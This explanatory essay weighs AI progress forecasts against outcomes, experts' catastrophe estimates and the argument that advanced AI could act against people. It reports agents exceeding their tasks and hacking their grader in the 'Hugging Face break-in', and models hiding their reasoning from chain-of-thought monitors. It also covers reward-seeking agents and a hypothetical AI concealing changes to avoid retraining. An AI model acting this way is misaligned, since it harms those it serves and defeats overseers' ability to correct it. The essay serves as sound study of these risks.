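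More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

### Whose expectations

Four results are a small sample, and other collections of forecasts show a more mixed record. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events in 2023 and judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". But Kelsey Piper and a co-author argued in a forum post that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. This fits with Grace's later surveys, in which respondents shortened their timelines by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

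Whether progress has outrun expectations also depends on what people were forecasting. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 forecasts from a public forecasting site and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of those other measures had much to do with AI progress. The list of the world's fastest supercomputers, for instance, mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations.

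The best evidence that AI progress has not generally surprised people comes from a survey AI Digest ran at the start of 2025. It asked 421 people, recruited mainly through the outlet's newsletter and posts on X, to predict end-of-year AI results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcome.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
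| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were an unusual group. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Progress in 2025 therefore exceeded the expectations of people who thought AI was mostly hype, but on benchmarks it roughly matched the forecasts of people who already expected fast progress.

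This is a small point in favour of the worried forecasters' judgement about pace. But within the sample, people who expected such machines after 2030 did at least as well as those who expected them sooner. Someone can also predict next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong by decades about when AI will replace human workers.

In 2026 progress began to exceed the forecasts of more optimistic people as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected, and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.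 Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies' combined rate passed $100 billion in July.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

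Todd had published an article arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that AI's critics were too cautious. But he reports his misses in both directions, and they have a plausible explanation. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which then continued. In the 2022 tournament, too, simply extrapolating existing trends had beaten the typical participant.

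### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel to track how opinions change. Its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons from software tasks. A model with a three-hour horizon at 80% succeeds four times in five on tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

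When the survey wave opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and about nine-tenths of the experts' figure, so the experts would be right only if progress almost stopped over the next seven months.

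A single model produced that jump, and the benchmark covers only software. It's also unclear how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, let alone do anything dangerous. Still, AI nearly passed the panellists' forecasts before they had finished answering, even though they knew the recent trend and had to look only eight months ahead.

The same people had also come to expect more of AI in general. The institute asked them in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, and 11%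 of participants lowered their answer by more than a point. But the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', and they now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts did.

Even so, the typical panellist almost certainly expected AGI much later than Hubinger does. The institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform nine out of ten professionals on nearly all their non-physical work, in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20% by 2039, and less by September 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. If only an AI of about that standard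 could kill everyone, then on the panel's dates his figure would require AGI to be more likely than not to do so soon after it arrived. Much of the disagreement may come from the difference in expected dates.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later, though critics have accused it of postponing its dates whenever they come close. The table shows the years by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI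 timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

The group moved its dates later during 2025, by nearly three years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. Several newspapers reported that the doomsday forecasters had backed down, and exaggerated the change by treating 2027 as the group's firm prediction. The group had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but even when they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027. Other people were also pushing their dates back at the time. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Malcolm Murray, a contributor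 to the International AI Safety Report, who attributed the shift to AI's uneven abilities and lack of practical skills.

In the spring, the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its forecast dates closer. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said the main reasons were faster growth in METR's time horizons and the sudden popularity of AI coding tools. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly closer again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

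The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

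Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. In the group's own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. This is probably the clearest case of progress exceeding the forecasts of the people who expected the most from it, but it relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate and described AI's share of the speed-up as a guess. The public version of its report leaves out the evidence that extra computing power cannot explain the change, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

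A forecast that moves three years later and then most of the way back within twenty months is a weak basis for any particular date. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so the revisions aren't a sign of bad faith. But anyone who dismissed the group in January because its dates had moved later should have taken it more seriously in November by the same reasoning.

### Forecasts that were too fast

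*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast, however, was slightly too low.

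In the most famous failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at their work within five years. Radiologists are still at work, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. By September 2026, the site had settled five well-known forecasts and graded four as misses. The other three misses were Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

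Five forecasts are a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be the boldest. They are still relevant because the forecasters include Hinton, Musk and Amodei, who are also among the most quoted people on extinction. Driverless cars are another standard example. A reader who commented on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited Musk's past promises about self-driving Teslas as a reason to give little weight to what company heads say. The same reader pointed out that Amodei had once put something like AGI two to three years away and gave the same estimate twenty months later.

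Todd's scoring suggests treating such statements as somewhat too optimistic. Over the eighteen months he studied, company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically arrived in six to eighteen. Hinton's forecast and the predictions about driverless cars were off by much more. In both cases AI did well on a narrow version of the task long before it could take over the job, because a radiologist does more than read scans and a car has to handle rare situations too.

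Language models may have a similar problem. The tasks in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate the optimists predict but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue is the main evidence against him, because customers have paid far more for AI than almost anyone expected. But as most forecasters, including Todd, had predicted, AI had not had a large effect on national output or employment as of October 2026.

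It is unclear how reassuring the slow economic effects are. An AI could do serious damage without first raising national output, and companies can be slow to adopt a tool that already works. But an AI that tried to take power from people would need to do long, untidy work in the real world without much help, and models have been weakest at that kind of work.

### Capability and harm

Superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities in 2022, but they may not have underestimated its danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked them a question that helps to test this: if AGI exists by 2070, how likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? The median answer was 1%, up from 0.38% without that assumption.

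According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which they took to mean cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply. Even if AGI were certain to arrive by then, their reasoning would imply an extinction risk of about 1%, a third of what domain experts had estimated without assuming AGI would arrive. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore came from different beliefs about what AGI would do. The forecasters who were most and least worried about AI also made much the same predictions of AI benchmark scores in 2030.

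The Forecasting Research Institute later gathered 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. To bring the two sides closer, the institute asked them to find events that could happen by 2030 and would most change their minds. A higher AI test score would probably change few minds if both sides already expect one.

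Forecasts of harm are also much harder to score than forecasts of ability. If people are still here in 2100, forecasters who put the risk at 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and those who put it at 3% will have given it 97%. Survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of less than 1.03. That is very weak evidence, and the years since 2022 provide even less.

Some forecasts bear more directly on danger than forecasts of test scores do. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did so. Many forecasters had wrongly doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in making such a weapon. The rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it could rise without anyone having used a model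 that way.

People can also raise their estimate of AI's power without expecting it to end badly. In the spring 2026 panel, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than any other group, yet 70% of them thought its overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. A superforecaster who now accepts that AGI is close might still put the chance of extinction at 1%. To reach Hubinger's 10%, she would also have to change her mind about how AGI would behave or whether people could stop it.

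## Why researchers say faster progress raises the danger

Several prominent researchers became more worried as AI progress sped up, but hardly any of them give speed as the only reason. Most also believe that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems do what people intend, and that belief makes fast progress look much more alarming.

### What changed their minds

Speed seems to have mattered most to Geoffrey Hinton. In May 2023, just after leaving Google to talk about the danger, he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to The Decoder. Fortune (2023) reports that he had "suddenly switched" his views and thought AI was already very close to overtaking people. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, adds that he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to human intelligence. That reason would matter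 even if progress were slow, because it concerns what machines can become.

In September 2026, Hinton again shortened his estimate of how soon AI could cause a catastrophe, on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. He had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. He did not explain the latest change. He called 10% a reasonable enough guess at the risk of extinction and 1% a silly one, but added that nobody knows how to calculate it. Axios credits him with an earlier estimate of 10–20%, so he seems to have changed his mind more about when the danger could come than about how large it is.

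Later that month he gave a reason unrelated to speed. He said that even with no malicious person involved, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Yoshua Bengio has also warned of an existential threat from AI since soon after ChatGPT appeared. He has argued that governments and businesses should prepare for every plausible scenario. This argument for caution under uncertainty would apply at almost any pace of AI progress. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* mentions that he issued another extinction warning in May 2026 but gives no reason for it, so the article is not evidence that faster progress prompted the warning.

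Three people with senior roles at AI companies gave fuller reasons in September 2026, and each combined speed with evidence that AI is hard to control. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cited "the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment", and his short statement for the OpenAI Foundation gives the same two reasons. He thinks AI could take over all of AI research in several months to several years. Six months after that, the field might have made more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also worries that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He had long considered this possible in theory, and recent incidents persuaded him that the concern was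 more than theoretical.

Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough, subjective numbers. For the 15% to imply a 10% chance of extinction, everyone would have to die in two-thirds of those cases, but he says only that most people could die.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says two things convinced him that frontier AI development must be paced. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets they hadn't been asked to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve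 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage would be comparable to a very bad hurricane season and far short of extinction, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards don't improve.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates his alarm in *An Alien Mind* (2026) to a night in mid-2023, when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. By September 2026, he had internal results suggesting that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He was also losing confidence in OpenAI's main way of checking on its models, which is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer, called the chain of thought. Newer models can do more without writing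 anything down, and they are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which gives the models an incentive to hide things.

Pachocki's point about monitoring links danger to a model's capability, regardless of how quickly the model was built. If more capable models are harder to monitor, a slower pace would help only if researchers used the extra time to find a better way to monitor them.

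The largest group to cite speed is the company employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026. In the text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They don't mention extinction, and they ask for the tools to slow development later if necessary. The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared and about 1,400 by September. By one count of the first day's signatures, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Many senior people signed, including Amodei and Pachocki, but the signatures don't establish that most employees agree.

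Nor can it show why most of the signatories signed. Only 70 of the 1,134 had left a public comment by 28 July, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Those who explained themselves mostly mentioned speed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Micah Carroll feared that safety work would fall behind when more dangerous models arrive every couple of weeks. But a Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters, which would be a problem at any pace.

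These statements draw on overlapping evidence, so they are not independent discoveries. Amodei and Pachocki both discuss the Hugging Face break-in, Christiano refers to recent incidents, and everyone is watching the same few companies. If the break-in reveals less about future AI than it seems to, all of them would have to reconsider their views.

### From speed to danger

The simplest effect of faster progress is that any dangerous capability arrives sooner. This raises the risk within a fixed period, such as Hubinger's decade, but not necessarily the overall risk. Someone who expected dangerous AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2032 should greatly raise her estimate of the risk over the next ten years, but might leave her estimate for the century unchanged.

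The risk for the century rises if speed also leaves people less prepared. Alignment researchers need time to find out why a method fails, and legislatures are slow even when they agree. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Slow progress also gives people more chances to see a small failure before a large one. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, its mistakes are likely to resemble ones people have already survived and studied, whereas a large jump in capability doesn't give people that practice.

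The value of extra time to prepare depends on when it comes. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models deceive, cheat and hack well enough to be worth studying. On this view, progress as fast as that of 2023 to 2026 could now add greatly to the danger, though it added little at the time.

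Surprising progress also shows that experts predict AI poorly. This is a weaker reason for alarm than some people think, because a forecaster who was wrong about the speed of progress could be either overestimating or underestimating the danger. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1%, then decides there is an even chance that her reasoning is worthless, in which case she would fall back on 5%. Her new estimate is about 2.6%. Someone who starts at 50% and has the same doubts and the same fallback drops to 27.5%. Admitting ignorance moves both estimates towards the fallback, and the record of AI progress can't establish what that fallback should be. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk is therefore a reason to doubt any confident estimate, whether it is 1% or 10%.

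Even if all of this is right, it shows only that very capable AI will arrive soon in a world that isn't ready. Extinction also depends on the other steps in Hubinger's claim, which concern the AI's aims, its means of killing everyone and people's response. Faster progress matters most for the response, because people have less time to notice and act, and somewhat for the aims, because alignment research may be less far along. It has little bearing on whether a disease or any other weapon could reach everyone.

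### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The best attempt to measure how much speed matters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers.

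| Global catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for a global catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths but could leave more than seven billion survivors, so the probability of extinction must be lower, perhaps much lower. Christiano also worries about a permanent loss of control in which few people die, which the question doesn't cover.

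Assuming rapid progress makes the experts' risk estimates five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030, though from a tiny base. Even then, the median expert is far from Hubinger, giving a 5% chance to an event far milder than extinction by 2050, while he gives more than 10% to extinction itself by 2036. Most of their disagreement would remain even if the median expert were persuaded that Hubinger is right about the speed of progress.

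In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system for safety reasons by 2030.

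However, the comparison doesn't isolate speed, because the two scenarios differ in how capable AI has become by 2030. Part of the gap therefore reflects the difference between powerful and weak AI. A cleaner test would compare forecasts for equally capable systems arriving in 2030 and in 2060. The figures for 2100 come closest to this, because AI could still become very powerful in the seventy years after a slow start. The experts' 2% suggests they think powerful AI would be safer if it arrived late, or that it might never arrive, but we can't tell which from this question.

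A simplified calculation shows how much a change of mind about speed should matter. Suppose that progress will be either slow or rapid, with nothing in between, and let *r* be the probability that it is rapid. Using the median answers for 2100,

P(catastrophe) = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2%.

Someone might put the risk of extinction at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the events of 2026 persuade her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate rises to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8%. The chance of rapid progress has tripled, but the overall risk has not quite doubled. If she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate would reach 10%, and it could rise further only if she also came to think rapid progress was more dangerous.

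The calculation leaves out outcomes between slow and rapid progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in the panel's first wave gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves about half for something in between. These shares are only a rough guide, because a reader who checked the underlying report disputed that summary. The calculation also treats the medians from two questions as one person's beliefs, though the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other.

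It also holds the 2% and the 10% fixed, which is harder to justify, because the events that make rapid progress look more likely can also reveal how AI behaves and how people react. Someone might decide that 10% was too low for the rapid scenario after seeing the Hugging Face break-in, or too high after seeing more than a thousand employees ask for the means to slow down.

### What would change people's minds

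If people disagreed about the risk mainly because they disagreed about how fast AI will progress, then news about that progress should bring their views on risk closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such evidence in a project with 22 forecasters, 11 sceptical of the risk and 11 worried about it. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, argued and searched for questions, with answers due by 2030, that would shift their estimates of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

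The two groups changed their estimates very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Their best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand, so an unexpected answer could narrow the gap further. To illustrate a fairly informative question, the institute describes a sceptic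 who starts at 1% and thinks the event in question has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.4%, which is still far below the worried group's. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.4%.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried participants were most interested in whether alignment research would succeed. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies, or AI trying to gain power, because they put little weight on long theoretical arguments. Many measures of AI capability and near-term economic effects were weak tests for both sides. The median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

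They did disagree about how fast the world would change afterwards. The median worried participant said AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, even with very capable machines. Progress on tests is little evidence against that assumption. An AI that quickly used its abilities to gain money, influence or control of important systems would be much better evidence.

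Fast progress even led some participants to lower their estimates. Of the six worried participants whose estimates fell, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which was far more capable than earlier models. A leap in capability can make the world safer if it frightens people early enough. This may have happened again in 2026, when faster progress and the break-in led Amodei and others to call for a slower pace.

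Twenty-two people are too few to represent any larger group, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. They also took part before the incidents of 2026, which are much closer than any test score to the demonstrations the sceptics asked for, so it would be worth asking them again. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so if a few prominent people did, many others could follow without much new evidence.

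### Motive, and AI that helps with safety

Faster progress alone tells us little about what an AI will try to do, because being able to kill people is not the same as wanting to. Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, goes further in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, claiming that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. Progress on tests supports this claim about motives no better than it supports the opposite claim. Under Hinton's worry about subgoals, an AI could be dangerous without disliking anyone, if it found that people were in its way.

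The modest point is still a serious problem for anyone who argues directly from capability to extinction. It is less of a problem for warnings about misuse, where a human supplies the motive. Franzen considers misuse the greater danger, and faster progress would give stronger tools to people who already want to do harm.

He also expects AI systems that share human aims to help defend people against those that don't, and several researchers who worry about speed partly agree. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the systems that create the danger are also likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. He thinks the risks are not fixed and that the right choices could make them very small. Pachocki considers the need for defences the strongest argument for continuing to build much smarter models quickly.

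Better AI may also help with alignment research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will find new ways to make models follow human intentions, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with other advances. The hope has some precedent. Pachocki points out that past advances in alignment and monitoring have come alongside general advances in AI, and he says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and alignment research, alignment would keep pace with capabilities, but governments would still have half as long to respond.

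There is reason to expect capability research to gain more than alignment research, because current training methods, Pachocki writes, generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Nobody can yet check as easily whether a model will behave well in a situation unlike any it has met, and a misaligned AI might give researchers answers that only looked right. Companies can partly offset this by choosing what to work on. Pachocki says OpenAI has passed up further gains in mathematics research because automated alignment research and self-improvement seemed more urgent, but self-improvement also speeds up capabilities.

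## Whether advanced AI would act against people

Hardly anyone would build an AI to attack humanity. The argument that an AI might attack people anyway has four steps, starting from how developers make these systems.

1. Training selects for behaviour. Developers adjust a model until it does well on the tasks they set. They don't write its aims into it, and they have no reliable way of reading them off afterwards.
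2. Several different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system may learn one that matches the intended aim only there.
3. Because of instrumental convergence, a system with the wrong aim has reasons to avoid correction and gather resources. Whatever it wants, it usually achieves more if it stays in operation, keeps its present aim and has more money, computers or influence.
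4. The more capable the system, the more it can do in pursuit of the wrong aim, and the harder it is for people to put things right.

Suppose a company trains an AI to run its customer service and rewards it whenever complaints fall. During training, the only way to reduce complaints is to solve customers' problems, so a system that aims to help customers behaves exactly like one that aims only for fewer complaints. Then the company lets the AI edit its website. A system that aims only for fewer complaints can now do better by making the complaint form hard to find. It also has a reason to hide the change if managers would retrain it on finding out. A weak system that did this would be a nuisance, but somebody would soon notice. A system with the same aim that could outwit its managers would be much harder to correct.

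Experiments show that the second step can happen. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained AI agents that could see a running measure of their own reward, such as a balance or a score. The agents learned to pursue the displayed number at the expense of the real task, even in subject areas they had not seen in training. These experiments do not establish how often ordinary training has this effect.

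### The strong version and the weaker one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think all four steps are close to certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts AIs that "will not hate us" but will pursue strange preferences to the point of human extinction. They argue that developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it, so it can turn out very different from what they trained it to be. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" in their view. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) reports that Soares spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well before he gave up. He would not predict when the disaster would come, but said it could be two years away or a dozen.

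For the title to be true, training must produce aims incompatible with human survival nearly every time, not just slightly wrong aims often. One argument for this is that only a tiny part of the vast range of possible aims includes keeping humans alive. But training does not pick aims at random. It begins with an enormous amount of human writing and then rewards behaviour that people approve of, which should make some aims far more likely than others.

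Reviewers have criticized similar gaps in the book. A review in Lawfare calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book never fully explains some of its premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence.

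Most worried researchers claim only that each step is plausible and that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Christiano's 15% chance of losing control within three years and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are claims of this sort. Finding the book unconvincing is therefore not in itself a reason to reject Hubinger's estimate. A person could go from near certainty to 10% just by thinking that developers will probably succeed in giving AI decent aims, or that a badly aimed AI would usually settle for less than everything.

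### Whether most aims lead to power

The third step could mean that power would be useful for most aims, which is hard to deny. It could also mean that a capable AI would therefore try to get enough power to threaten humanity. Money is useful for almost anything a person might want, yet few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and they care about other things as well.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs the stronger claim, and that its leading defences, an informal argument that starts from misalignment and mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish it. This removes a supposed proof that AI would seek power over people, but it doesn't show that AI wouldn't.

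Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates the idea in terms of decision theory and finds some truth in it. But it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know its final goals. For example, whether a fortune or a high public office gives someone more power depends on what they hope to do. Tarsney finds the prediction more reliable for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligence than that of present systems. Hubinger has a superintelligence in mind, but nobody can observe one yet.

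### The agents that left their test environments

Until 2026, almost all the evidence about misaligned behaviour came from experiments designed to look for it. That changed in the summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out intrusions. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies then paused some of their testing. The incidents are useful here mainly as evidence about why the agents intruded.

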